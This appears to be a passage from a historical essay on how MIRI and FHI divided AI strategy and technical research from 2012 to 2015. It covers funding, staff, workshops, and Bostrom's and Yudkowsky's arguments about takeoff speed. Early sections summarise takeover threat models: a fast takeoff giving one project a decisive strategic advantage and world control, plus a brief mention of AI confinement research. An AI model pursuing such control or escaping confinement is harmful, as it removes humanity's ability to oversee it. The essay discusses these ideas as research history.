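4. Once I is larger than c, the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. Bostrom called this point the "crossover". If R is still constant, each improvement speeds up the next, and c + I grows exponentially.
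5. If R falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. If R rises in proportion to total effort, the two cancel out, and the system goes on improving at a steady rate with no explosion.

The argument therefore depends mostly on what happens to R around the human level. Bostrom gave several reasons to think it could be low there. A project might be held up by a single missing idea and advance quickly once someone found it. An AI that could read well could absorb much of what people have written. Its owners could also run it on many more computers if they had the money.

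He added Yudkowsky's point that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is small on any scale that includes other animals. An AI that took decades to reach the idiot's level might therefore pass Einstein's soon afterwards.

The obvious objection is that R could rise sharply once the easy improvements ran out, as it does in many fields of research. Nobody had measured recalcitrance, and it isn't clear what the units would be. The ratio is useful mainly for identifying the source of disagreements about takeoff, though it can't resolve them. In Berkeley, Yudkowsky tried to answer much the same question in his 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion.

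### Whether the leader would win

A project has a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead in technology and other resources to take complete control of the world. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain such an advantage. He thought the answer depended on how long the takeoff lasted compared with the leader's head start. Judging by past races for important technologies, he expected the head start to be between a few months and a few years.

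A head start matters more when growth is faster. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential curve six months apart. If c + I doubles every five years, the leader's total is only about 7 percent higher than the follower's. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, so its total is about 67 million times the follower's.

A fast takeoff would therefore probably leave one project in charge, while a slow takeoff would leave several competitors. Bostrom called a world with a single highest authority a "singleton", a term that the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* traces to a paper he published in 2006.

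The example assumes the follower stays six months behind. A spy or a departing employee could shorten the gap, and the leader could choose to share its work. Governments might also intervene in a project they knew about. Bostrom discussed such possibilities, but they are hard to estimate and matter less the faster the takeoff.

### The order in which technologies should arrive

Even if people will eventually invent several dangerous technologies, they can still influence which comes first. Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for the strategy of slowing down technologies that add to existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it.

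Suppose that advanced nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 percent chance. A controlled superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make a superintelligence safe. People therefore face only the 20 percent risk if superintelligence comes first, but a total risk of 28 percent if nanotechnology comes first, because they then face both dangers.

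That seems to favor getting superintelligence early, but researchers could use a delay to work on control. If the extra years cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 percent, the total risk when nanotechnology comes first falls to 19 percent, and waiting becomes slightly better. The value of delay in Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the kind of technical work MIRI was taking up. A strategist in Oxford needed to estimate how fast that work could go, and MIRI's workshops were among the few places where anyone could have learned enough to do so.

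Bostrom also worried that engineers could learn enough from research on whole brain emulation to build a crude imitation of the brain before anyone managed a faithful copy. This risk weakened the argument that work on emulation was safer than work on AI because an emulation would start with a person's motives. FHI had written the roadmap for emulation, so the warning applied to its own earlier work.

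The AI developer Ben Goertzel (2015) objected to the book's politics in an article also called *Superintelligence*. He read Bostrom as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps to the point of allowing only a few government-approved researchers to work on it. Bostrom doesn't go that far in the book's closing chapters, where he mostly recommends cooperation between projects and more research on strategy and control.

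Oxford later emphasized the control chapters. In a case study for the REF, Britain's official assessment of university research, it credited the book with improving understanding of how to make a superintelligence beneficial instead of harmful. Universities write these case studies to show their work at its best, so this is weak evidence of the book's influence, but it is better evidence that Oxford saw the problem MIRI had chosen as part of the book's subject.

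### MIRI's help with the book

In its review of 2013, MIRI counted the more than 100 hours its staff spent commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*, a book by FHI's director, as part of its own strategy research. It also counted more than 15 hours spent on a book about brain emulation by the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate.

MIRI's contribution to the book went beyond the hundred hours, which is about two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person and little compared with the years Bostrom spent. The comparison of the village idiot with Einstein came from Yudkowsky, as did coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for extrapolating human values that Bostrom discussed at length. Bostrom had also been exchanging ideas with Shulman for years.

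Muehlhauser's reading group had worked from the draft. After publication, MIRI issued its reading guide, which divided the book into weekly sections. An online *Superintelligence Reading Group* worked through them, starting with the growth of the world economy over very long periods and the recent history of AI. MIRI hoped the guide would help more people finish the book and draw more researchers into strategy.

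MIRI also planned to use the book in its own arguments. In the LessWrong discussion *If the year was 1960, which would you rather have?*, a reader suggested that MIRI might eventually show that Friendly AI was a top priority for donors. A commenter who evidently worked at MIRI added that this would be "in collaboration with FHI", and that MIRI would probably build its case on Bostrom's book once it was published. This is about the closest anyone came to describing a joint plan in public, though it concerned persuasion more than research.

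### What FHI's money was for

According to Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School's programme gave FHI £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, though the school's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* gives 2015 as the end of the grant. A private donor added £225,000. The donor was probably Alexander Tamas, whose gift paid for Dewey's fellowship, because the sum is almost exactly what FHI said one researcher cost for three years.

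The grant funded research on long-range technological change and its effects on society, which could include AI strategy but didn't have to. The programme's best-known result came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who developed a way to estimate which occupations machines could take over. Many people quoted their figure that 47 percent of jobs might be at risk, and according to Sandberg, many misunderstood it. Their study was about the labor market and had little bearing on superintelligence.

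The programme also brought in Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organized several of FHI's AI conferences. Stuart Russell gave the keynote at the one in September 2013. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts about when AI would reach human ability, following a smaller survey that Sandberg and Bostrom had published in 2011. According to Sandberg, such surveys found little consensus, and there was good reason to doubt the forecasts, whether individual or combined.

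FHI's other large source of income was the insurer Amlin, which paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on systemic risk. In December 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR* that FHI had failed to replace a grant that had ended, and had then depended heavily on the insurance project to keep its most important researchers and the staff who ran the institute.

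He admitted that the project took some researchers' time, and hoped to release them for existential risk work later. He also thought that good research on a conventional subject would earn FHI academic credibility, some of which might carry over to its more speculative work. In retrospect, Sandberg judged the collaboration "not a natural fit". It produced a scoring system for systemic risk in 2015, and FHI later passed the research to another Oxford institute.

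The insurance money may have helped Bostrom finish his book. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Bostrom lost a lot of time to administration, and that industry funding had allowed FHI to hire a project manager and an office administrator who also worked as Bostrom's assistant. FHI had earlier employed a research assistant for the book and thought it money well spent, but by the end of 2013 it could not afford one full-time.

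FHI also had to satisfy the university. Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom tried to protect his staff from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. In the years around MIRI's decision, though, that pressure was still considerable. Armstrong said FHI judged itself partly by how many papers it got into journals, and Ó hÉigeartaigh said a researcher typically produced about four papers a year.

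This affected the kind of strategy research Oxford could do. A long monograph from a university press suited both the subject and the university. FHI's academic funders would have given little credit for the short, informal posts that Dai wanted from MIRI, even if such posts were more useful to other strategists.

### What FHI told donors

FHI seems to have issued no annual reports between 2011 and 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, who had asked it not to keep the reports online. FHI's exchanges with prospective donors are therefore the best public record of its plans.

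The earliest statement is *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a LessWrong post by a reader who had been corresponding with Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh. It is probably from mid-November 2012, because a commenter from the Singularity Institute mentioned that Yudkowsky was spending that week on an open problem with a group of visitors. The table compares the post with the two later statements.

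| | November 2012 | December 2013 | April 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 full-time researchers | 13 staff | 12 staff, including 9 researchers |
| Research FHI wanted to add | More on machine intelligence; synthetic biology; surveillance | Synthetic biology; surveillance; the basic concepts of existential risk | Synthetic biology; history of science and technology; science and technology studies |
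| AI risk | An area for expansion | To be maintained | Not among the areas for new researchers |

After April 2013, AI moved down FHI's list. FHI may have felt better supplied, with Dewey in place and the book nearly finished. The statements also describe only what FHI would do with extra money, not its full research plans. But they give no sign that FHI felt it had to fill a gap left by MIRI's change of direction.

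In December 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh ranked hiring new researchers last among FHI's uses for a donation, together with freeing existing ones from their obligations to funders. A reserve fund came first. FHI had used up its reserves the year before to keep Armstrong and Sandberg on between grants, and several other researchers' funding was due to run out in late 2014. Projects that academic funders wouldn't support came second, followed by core staff and then a research assistant. He said the order changed with circumstances and reflected what was hardest to fund elsewhere.

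Armstrong had given a more direct answer about AI in 2012. He said that with unrestricted money, FHI could hire people, offer longer contracts and follow the terms of its grants less slavishly, which would probably mean more work on AI risk. On this account, restrictions on its funding held back FHI's AI research. MIRI could have changed that by sending donors to Oxford, but not by publishing fewer strategy papers.

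Armstrong was also asked how FHI worked with similar organizations, and he answered, "Not much". FHI had some contact with the Singularity Institute but tended to deal with particular people, such as Hanson. FHI's researchers pursued their own projects and met to exchange ideas. An institute run this way would have found it hard to accept a share of another group's research program.

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want to draw donations away from groups like MIRI, but he valued private gifts because they came without restrictions. For other funding, he wrote in 2013, he preferred companies that would have spent the money sponsoring rugby teams.

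Dewey made another appeal on LessWrong in September 2014, two months after the book came out. He said many people misunderstood FHI's finances, and that belonging to an ancient university did not guarantee funding or stability. Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, agreed in the comments. One reader who liked MIRI's aims preferred to give to FHI because MIRI's approach seemed too narrow, given how little anyone knew about the possible threats.

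At the end of 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute reported more than 20 publications and policy reports and over 1,000 media pieces about its research. It told supporters that *Superintelligence* had been the highlight of the year.

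## The strategy and forecasting research MIRI kept

While Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence* in Oxford, MIRI was still publishing far more items on strategy than on mathematics. For 2013, MIRI counted 4 self-published papers, 4 papers intended for journals, 4 book chapters, 23 analysis posts and 16 interviews with experts. Three of the four journal papers had FHI authors, so some of this work belonged to both institutes.

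The April 2013 plan had given strategy a minority of the research budget, though MIRI doesn't seem to have published the exact share. The long list is compatible with that plan because most of the items took little staff time. An interview took a few hours, a short post 5 to 25 hours and an in-depth post 10 to 60. At those rates, the 39 posts and interviews took between about 200 and 950 hours, at most about half of one person's working year. The book chapters took even less time in 2013 because they had been written in 2011 and 2012.

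Counts are even more misleading for the following year. The table combines the 2013 figures with those in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015).

| | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy papers and chapters | 12 | 5 |
| Analysis posts | 23 | 15 |
| Expert interviews | 16 | 54 |
| All strategy items | 51 | 74 |
| Technical papers and reports | 10 | 14 |

MIRI deliberately cut its strategy research in 2014, yet its total count of strategy items rose by almost half. Excluding interviews, the count fell from 35 to 20, and two of the five papers from 2014 were already on the 2013 list. The technical count has similar problems, because 7 of the 10 items for 2013 were short reports from the December workshop.

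A budget share can also understate how much strategy work MIRI did. The time set aside for strategy in 2013 was nearly all of Shulman's year and most of Yudkowsky's first quarter, or about five of their eight combined quarters. Strategy could therefore take more than half of their time and still be a minority of a budget that also paid for workshops and visiting mathematicians. Some of the work, such as the staff's comments on Bostrom's drafts, left no public record.

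### Yudkowsky on the returns to thinking

Yudkowsky's strategy research that winter produced a 93-page report, released on 29 April, 16 days after MIRI announced its turn to mathematics, according to MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013). The report returned to a late 2008 online debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky hoped the report would be a more compact and coherent successor to that debate, and that economists would take up its questions.

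In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", the gains an AI makes each time it uses its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms. In Bostrom's terms, the question is what happens to recalcitrance.

Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because it depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that appeared after a delay. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could control the reaction because he understood how the atoms behaved and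 had not assumed that the pattern in earlier readings would continue.

Yudkowsky didn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI. He used k as a label for three positions in the debate.

| Return on reinvestment | Expected result | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Self-improvement fizzles out | Many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain |
| k slightly above 1 | AIs gradually speed up the whole economy | World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and one AI is small beside seven billion people |
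| k well above 1, with little delay | One AI improves explosively | Human intelligence evolved without exponentially longer periods of selection, and people have never been able to upgrade their own brains |

In a simple mathematical form of the first position, w units of work yield an improvement of log(w). With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield an improvement of 3. Adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 and trying again yields 3.001, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

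Yudkowsky wanted to test such positions against history, but the historical cases seem to support different conclusions. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, which suggests that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. Intel's spending on research grew exponentially, but the power of its chips grew even faster. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and seem to get much more than four times the practical benefit. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970.

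He argued that these cases don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of investment, and that a good model should fit all of them. Picking one case as the natural precedent for AI largely decides the answer in advance. The cases also need careful reading. For example, he took the growth of human ancestors' brains as a sign that better wiring had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, not as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size.

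His treatment of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, shows what he meant by looking for causes.

1. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months.
2. Now suppose that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes 9 months, and the one after that takes 4.5.
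3. The total time is 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ..., which never exceeds 36 months. On paper, computers become infinitely fast within three years.

Yudkowsky did not believe the result literally, since physical limits would stop the process, but he took the calculation as a hint that faster researchers would break the old trend. The natural objection is that the "difficulty" of making a better chip can't be measured the way transistors can be counted. He replied with an extreme case. Minds running a million times faster than people would live through the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, and they would hardly need another 18 months to design the next chip. This is a good answer to anyone who simply extends the old curve, but it doesn't establish how quickly the difficulty rises, which is needed to estimate the speed of an explosion.

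The report therefore proposed a research program. Researchers would first restate each person's position as a set of growth curves and list the historical facts that were supposed to rule out the alternatives. Next they would put the positions into a common format so readers could compare their assumptions. Finally, and much more ambitiously, they would assign probabilities to a wide range of models and update them on the historical record. Yudkowsky thought the program would take at least a doctoral thesis and expected only a few rough yes-or-no answers from it.

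He also doubted that it would change MIRI's plans. He already expected an intelligence explosion, so a model that predicted one would mainly help persuade newcomers. Only a surprising result against an explosion would have made him change course. The report therefore makes a rather weak case for spending more of MIRI's money on the subject, even though he thought the question enormously important.

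Yudkowsky was even more pessimistic about forecasting when AI would arrive. He wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His median estimate differed from Shulman's by 45 years, although the two had worked together for years. This gave MIRI a reason to do less of this forecasting, whether or not anyone in Oxford was doing it.

### Grace on progress in algorithms

Yudkowsky's program needed data, and MIRI commissioned some from Katja Grace, a visiting researcher. MIRI released her report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), on 2 August (MIRI, 2013). Grace reasoned that once the most intelligent minds are software, they may improve as fast as their algorithms do, so the history of existing algorithms might suggest how fast such minds would improve.

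Grace collected results from competitions, rating lists and published benchmarks. Where possible, she estimated the progress in a field's algorithms by taking the total improvement and subtracting the part that faster hardware probably explained.

The cleanest data came from Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Programs competed on the same hardware in 2007 and 2009 and on slightly different hardware in 2011. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions. On average, the best time fell 35 percent in two years, or about 19 percent a year.

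| Domain | Measured progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | About 19 percent less time per year on the repeated problems | Probably nearly all |
| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess and one handicap stone a year in Go | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Large speedups | About half |
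| Mixed integer programming, a kind of optimization | Speed roughly doubled every year | Nearly all, since the tests used modern hardware throughout |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy; faster progress on some vision tasks | No clear estimate |

Overall, Grace estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and so made up between a third and a half of total progress. Measured in doublings of speed, this means that if better hardware made a program about 1,000 times faster, better algorithms would have made it a further 32 to 1,000 times faster, approximately.

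Other results are relevant to how abrupt an intelligence explosion might be. Progress was fairly smooth over periods of a few years, though on one list almost all the recent improvement in chess programs came in a single jump. Solving times also improved most for the SAT problems that originally took longest. Problems that took more than 100 seconds at first became about 24 percent quicker to solve each year, compared with 9 percent for those that took less than a second. This suggests that progress on a problem slows as it becomes easier, which is mild evidence of diminishing returns.

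Grace called the report "a collection of first glances" and was open about its weaknesses. People tend to publish figures for algorithms that have improved quickly, and researchers tend to improve whatever they can easily measure. The physics and optimization results are particularly doubtful because their authors chose the examples after seeing the progress. The headline figures are also approximate. Grace's summary puts progress on SAT at 5 to 15 percent a year, less than the 19 percent in the detailed results.

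A more basic limitation is that Grace could usually measure improvement but not the effort behind it. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much a given amount of thinking increases ability. To work that out from a chess program that gained 50 points in a year, one would also need to know how many people worked on it and for how long.

The report's machine learning results became outdated fastest. Grace quoted an email from the researcher Yann LeCun about an image recognition contest in October 2012, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent and everyone else had about 25 percent. This was an early success for the neural networks that soon dominated AI, but the report included it only as an anecdote near the end. By 2017, AI Impacts, a project Grace helped found after the report, was warning readers that progress in machine learning had since sped up.

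The report reached some academics. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, cited it as earlier work on SAT and factoring. They complained that claims about algorithmic progress often rested on inadequate data or narrow problems, and they based their own study on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. This is only one citation, but it came from outside the field of AI risk, where MIRI had expected strategy research to have trouble getting attention. Grace's question probably reached outside readers because they could be interested in it without believing in an intelligence explosion.

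### Muehlhauser's review

When Muehlhauser reviewed MIRI's strategy work in February 2014, his only evidence was web traffic figures, his own impressions and conversations with a few people who followed the work.

He thought interviews were the most efficient way to achieve some of his aims, such as learning what experts believed and getting to know them. The traffic figures partly support him. Interviews with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the chip researcher Hadi Esmaeilzadeh each had about 13,500 page views, compared with 3,500 for the page on Yudkowsky's report. But those figures exclude downloads of the report itself, and page views don't measure whether readers learned anything.

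Muehlhauser planned to publish at least four interviews a month in 2014, based on the lesson about strategy research he was most confident in. MIRI averaged 4.5 a month, but halfway through the year it gave interviews a lower priority because each new one seemed to add less.

He also preferred exposition to new strategy research, which made sense while MIRI and FHI still had a backlog of unexplained ideas. He advised MIRI to avoid large strategy projects because the year's work had changed his mind so little. Two interviews had slightly shifted his views, one with Esmaeilzadeh on Moore's law and another on automated mathematical reasoning. Studies of how well people plan decades ahead had made only a little progress toward testing MIRI's assumptions. He hoped the work would help other researchers, but thought it would take several years to find out. Yudkowsky's report had led to Grace's,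 for example, but only because MIRI paid for Grace's.

So Muehlhauser thought strategy research had value but needed many more people than MIRI had. The graduate students he hoped to interest in it could be based anywhere.

### AI Impacts

Grace continued her forecasting work, and in 2014 she and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts, a website that collects evidence about when and how advanced AI will arrive. According to AI Impacts, it grew out of an experiment in comparing charitable causes through structured arguments. Its founders turned to AI when they realized how little anyone had researched or documented the considerations behind AI risk. AI Impacts was therefore not a spin-off of MIRI's strategy program.

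MIRI was nevertheless involved almost from the beginning. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) announced in January that a donor had given money specifically to improve the site, and that MIRI had helped move it to a better platform. It described Grace as a part-time MIRI researcher and Christiano as a frequent collaborator. The site covered largely the same questions as Yudkowsky's report and Bostrom's book: when AI would surpass people, how fast it would then develop and how much warning people would get. In June 2015, Grace reported on AI Impacts that the project had been re-examining MIRI's old database of AI predictions, which Armstrong and Sotala had used in their joint paper.

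The funding for this research was small and came from outside MIRI's general funds. MIRI said in March 2015 that it was happy to support such research if donors had earmarked money for it and it needed little management. In July, *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $8,700 from FHI to support the work until September and $49,310 from FLI for the year after that. FHI was therefore paying for some strategy research in Berkeley a year after MIRI said it was leaving most of that research to FHI. Together, the two grants could pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

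The two institutes' staff also worked together on AI Impacts' best-known study, a large survey of machine learning researchers about the future of AI. AI Impacts ran it with researchers from Yale and FHI. According to AI Impacts, the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed journal article of 2017. Through the survey, a Berkeley project took a leading part in a kind of forecasting that Müller and Bostrom had recently been doing at Oxford.

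AI Impacts also stayed at MIRI. In October 2023, its wiki listed four full-time staff and still named MIRI as the group's home. FHI closed in 2024.

MIRI stopped treating forecasting as a good use of its general funds and its main researchers' time, but it continued to house and support people who did it with other money. The claim that MIRI left forecasting to Oxford is therefore mostly wrong. Its review of 2014 credits FHI, CSER, FLI and others with public outreach, building coalitions and dealing with grantmakers and policymakers, but doesn't describe forecasting as Oxford's job. It adds that the real division of labor was more complex. In 2015 the forecasting that remained in Berkeley was little more than the work of one part-time researcher, so FHI may well have been doing more in total, but Oxford was helping to pay for Grace's work rather than replacing it.

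## People and workshops shared by the two institutes

FHI helped pay for Katja Grace's work in Berkeley, and she was one of several people with ties to both institutes. If MIRI's 2013 decision had divided the work between the institutes, some strategists would probably have moved to Oxford and some technical researchers to Berkeley. The table lists the posts of five people who might show this pattern. Several FHI dates come from the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which took them partly from LinkedIn, so they may be slightly off.

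| | Post at MIRI | Post at FHI | Main work around 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | Research fellow until about autumn 2013 | Research associate by September 2013 and still in February 2021 | Strategy |
| Daniel Dewey | Research associate, apparently still in early 2014 | Research fellow from 2012, with funding until summer 2015 | Technical safety |
| Stuart Armstrong | None as of early 2014 | Research fellow from September 2011 | Technical safety and forecasting |
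| Nick Beckstead | None | Research fellow, June 2013 to November 2014 | Strategy and policy |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Intern from April 2011; executive director, November 2011 to May 2015 | None | Management and strategy |

Only Shulman went from a MIRI post to an FHI one after April 2013, and it isn't clear that FHI employed him.

### Changes of employer

Shulman had written about AI strategy since at least 2009, the year given for his paper "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" in Timelines' *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. In early September 2013 Muehlhauser still spoke of MIRI paying Shulman's salary, but Shulman appears in GiveWell's notes of 25 September as a research associate of FHI. On 27 November MIRI announced an FHI technical report, "Racing to the Precipice", to which Shulman had contributed "during his time as a MIRI research fellow". He had therefore left the fellowship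 by then, probably that autumn.

Carl Shulman is the best candidate for someone who followed strategy research to Oxford, but an FHI research associate did not necessarily have a job there. In April 2014 FHI's budget paid for 12 staff, and Beckstead separately recorded that FHI supported four research associates. Robin Hanson had the same title while he was a professor in the United States. The EA Forum profile *Carl Shulman*, last edited in February 2021, also lists a past job as director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work. The profile doesn't date that job, but Shulman may well have earned most of his living outside FHI after he left MIRI.

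Carl Shulman's research changed less than his job title. He had already been writing about arms races at MIRI. "Racing to the Precipice" models competition to develop AI; he worked on it in Berkeley, and FHI published it. He had also written papers with Bostrom before April 2013.

Neither Shulman nor MIRI seems to have said publicly why he left. MIRI had planned its strategy work for the year around him, so the April decision probably did not push him out. His departure may instead have made it easier for MIRI to leave that work to Oxford later. When MIRI decided in early 2014 to stop running large strategy projects, it had already lost the person best able to run them, and he was still working with FHI.

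MIRI attributed one departure to its change of direction. According to Timelines, it announced on 18 April 2013, five days after publishing the new strategy, that Ioven Fables, an executive assistant, was leaving because a research organization had different operational needs. Fables had no known connection with Oxford.

Beckstead joined FHI two months after MIRI's decision. FHI more likely hired him then because it had finally found the money than because it wanted a strategist to take over MIRI's work. In the questions he sent to Ó hÉigeartaigh before their interview in April 2014, Beckstead suggested that he was one of the people FHI had wanted to hire a year earlier but could not afford. He did not hold a post at MIRI when he joined, and he already knew people at FHI.

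At FHI, Beckstead did the kind of work that MIRI later said it was leaving to others. He wrote a policy brief called "Unprecedented Technological Risks" with several colleagues, and he and the philosopher Toby Ord wrote a chapter on existential risk for the 2014 report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. Both dealt with dangerous technologies in general. He left FHI in November 2014, five months after MIRI announced that it was relying on FHI for most strategy research.

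In May 2015, two years after the turn to mathematics, Muehlhauser announced that he would leave MIRI and join GiveWell on 1 June. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) explained that he wanted to do research, and recalled that he had been reluctant to give up a research position when MIRI's board asked him to run the organization in 2011. MIRI had little room by then for the strategy research he had once done, but he did not give that as a reason. He said he was as enthusiastic about MIRI as ever and would remain a donor and close adviser.

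Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, had arrived through the mathematics program, although Muehlhauser also praised his judgment on strategy.

By August 2016 Muehlhauser was a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* records his interview with Shulman about how to decide which beings deserve moral concern. Both men were among the people who had done most of MIRI's strategy work, but neither worked for MIRI at the time of the interview.

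### Dewey's two affiliations

Dewey took a job in Oxford in 2012, a year before MIRI turned to mathematics, though one would expect a technical researcher to move the other way from the division of labor between the institutes. In a 2011 paper on value learning, he asked how an agent could learn what to value instead of starting with a fixed goal. MIRI later counted it among only three "somewhat technical" papers in its published Friendly AI research from 2000 to 2012. Peter de Blanc, who had left MIRI by the time of the count, wrote the other two.

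Dewey seems to have kept his tie to MIRI. In its review of 2013, MIRI called de Blanc a "former MIRI researcher" but Dewey a "MIRI research associate", which suggests that Dewey's title was still current. MIRI also gave this title to Paul Christiano, who was at the University of California, so a research associate could have a main post elsewhere. In December 2012, Dewey was helping to organize FHI's conference on the impacts and risks of general AI, according to the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*.

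Dewey could do technical work at a philosophy institute because his private funding left him almost entirely free to choose his subject. The post did not result from MIRI's decision, and MIRI had no control over it.

In an online question session in June 2015, Soares said that MIRI had directed several donors to FHI the previous year because FHI's funding gap was much larger than MIRI's. He gave no amounts, so it is hard to know how much this mattered, but Armstrong had said that FHI needed unrestricted gifts to do more work on AI risk.

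### Technical research by FHI's own staff

Armstrong was at FHI throughout this period and often worked on the kind of problem MIRI studied. His fellowship is usually dated from September 2011, but he must have had an earlier connection with FHI, because he wrote his report on utility indifference there in 2010.

In March 2010, Armstrong attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory with Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Anna Salamon and others. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, and this group was interested in agents whose choices other agents can predict or copy. The workshop led to a mailing list. MIRI said that much of the recent progress on the subject came from the list, and credited most of it to people outside MIRI, including Armstrong.

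In June 2015, Nate Soares was asked what would happen if MIRI disappeared. He named Stuart Armstrong and Stuart Russell as the people who would still be working directly on the technical problems, and added that he would want many more.

Another answer in the same session seems to contradict this. Soares said that, as far as he knew, nobody outside MIRI was doing Friendly AI research in the sense of working toward a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. He allowed that methods for confining an AI, or for making learning algorithms easier to understand, might count under a broader definition. FHI had worked on confinement for years, so under that definition it was already doing technical safety research. MIRI was nearly alone under the narrower definition because that definition described MIRI's own program.

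FHI soon hired more people for this work, including Owain Evans, who joined in 2015. He studied how a system could infer what people want from what they do, which is difficult because people make mistakes and have limited time and willpower. For example, a program that observed someone repeatedly putting off a medical appointment might infer that the person did not care about their health. Evans modeled such limitations explicitly so that the system would not treat a failure of planning as a preference.

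FLI gave Evans $227,212 for a project on learning human preferences, and MIRI announced in *Grants and fundraisers* that it would collaborate on the project. By 2015, some of the research on this subject, which Steinhardt had preferred to the Löbian obstacle, was based in Oxford, with MIRI as a partner.

### The mathematics workshops of 2013

The two institutes' technical researchers also met regularly. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Armstrong and Dewey, FHI's two technical safety researchers, among the 12 participants at the workshop in Berkeley from 3 to 24 April 2013. Both may have been there when MIRI published its new strategy, announcing its turn to mathematics, on 13 April, though only five participants stayed for all three weeks.

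FHI hosted a workshop in return from 23 to 29 November. Yudkowsky was the only MIRI staff member among the 11 participants. Armstrong, Dewey and Jacob Hilton were from Oxford, and six others came from universities or research institutes elsewhere in Europe, including Cambridge, Munich and Freiburg. Only two of the 13 people at the next workshop, in Berkeley, gave a European affiliation. The Oxford meeting therefore probably gave MIRI access to logicians and computer scientists who would not have traveled to California.

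The participants worked on agents that reason about themselves, on probabilistic logic, and on the problem of logical omniscience. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. For example, someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may not know whether a particular 50-digit number is prime, and could reasonably assign a probability to its being prime until they have done the calculation. The participants wanted to know how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

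Participants in MIRI's July workshop had shown that an agent can go wrong by taking the obvious approach of treating mathematics somewhat like science and becoming more confident in a general claim as it checks more cases.

1. Take the claim that every whole number is the sum of four squares, counting zero as a square. An agent that does not know the proof can test one number after another. It never finds an exception, so its confidence should approach 1.
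2. Now take the claim that there is a larger prime above every number. The agent can keep finding primes, but at every stage it faces a rival claim: there are no primes beyond the largest one found so far.
3. That rival is also a general claim with no known exceptions. Once the agent finds another prime, it can reject the rival, but a new one immediately takes its place.
4. An agent that puts too much trust in claims of this kind can therefore become ever more confident that the primes are about to run out. In the limit, it may give a probability of zero to the truth.

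The July participants proved that this can happen when an agent's probabilities approach 1 for every true claim of the simpler kind, where a computer can check each case. The November workshop had the same general subject, but MIRI reported its results together with those of the December workshop in Berkeley, so the two are hard to separate.

The workshop also helped FHI recruit Jan Leike, who attended from the University of Freiburg. He went to another MIRI workshop in June 2015, while at the Australian National University, and joined FHI in 2016.

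### Oxford discusses the technical agenda

In July 2014, a month after MIRI said it was leaving most strategy research to FHI, the two institutes held a workshop in Oxford under MIRIx, a program MIRI had launched that year. According to FHI, the workshop was meant to develop the technical agenda for AI safety. Participants proposed ideas for technical research, commented on topics already in the agenda, and suggested strategic considerations for deciding what to add.

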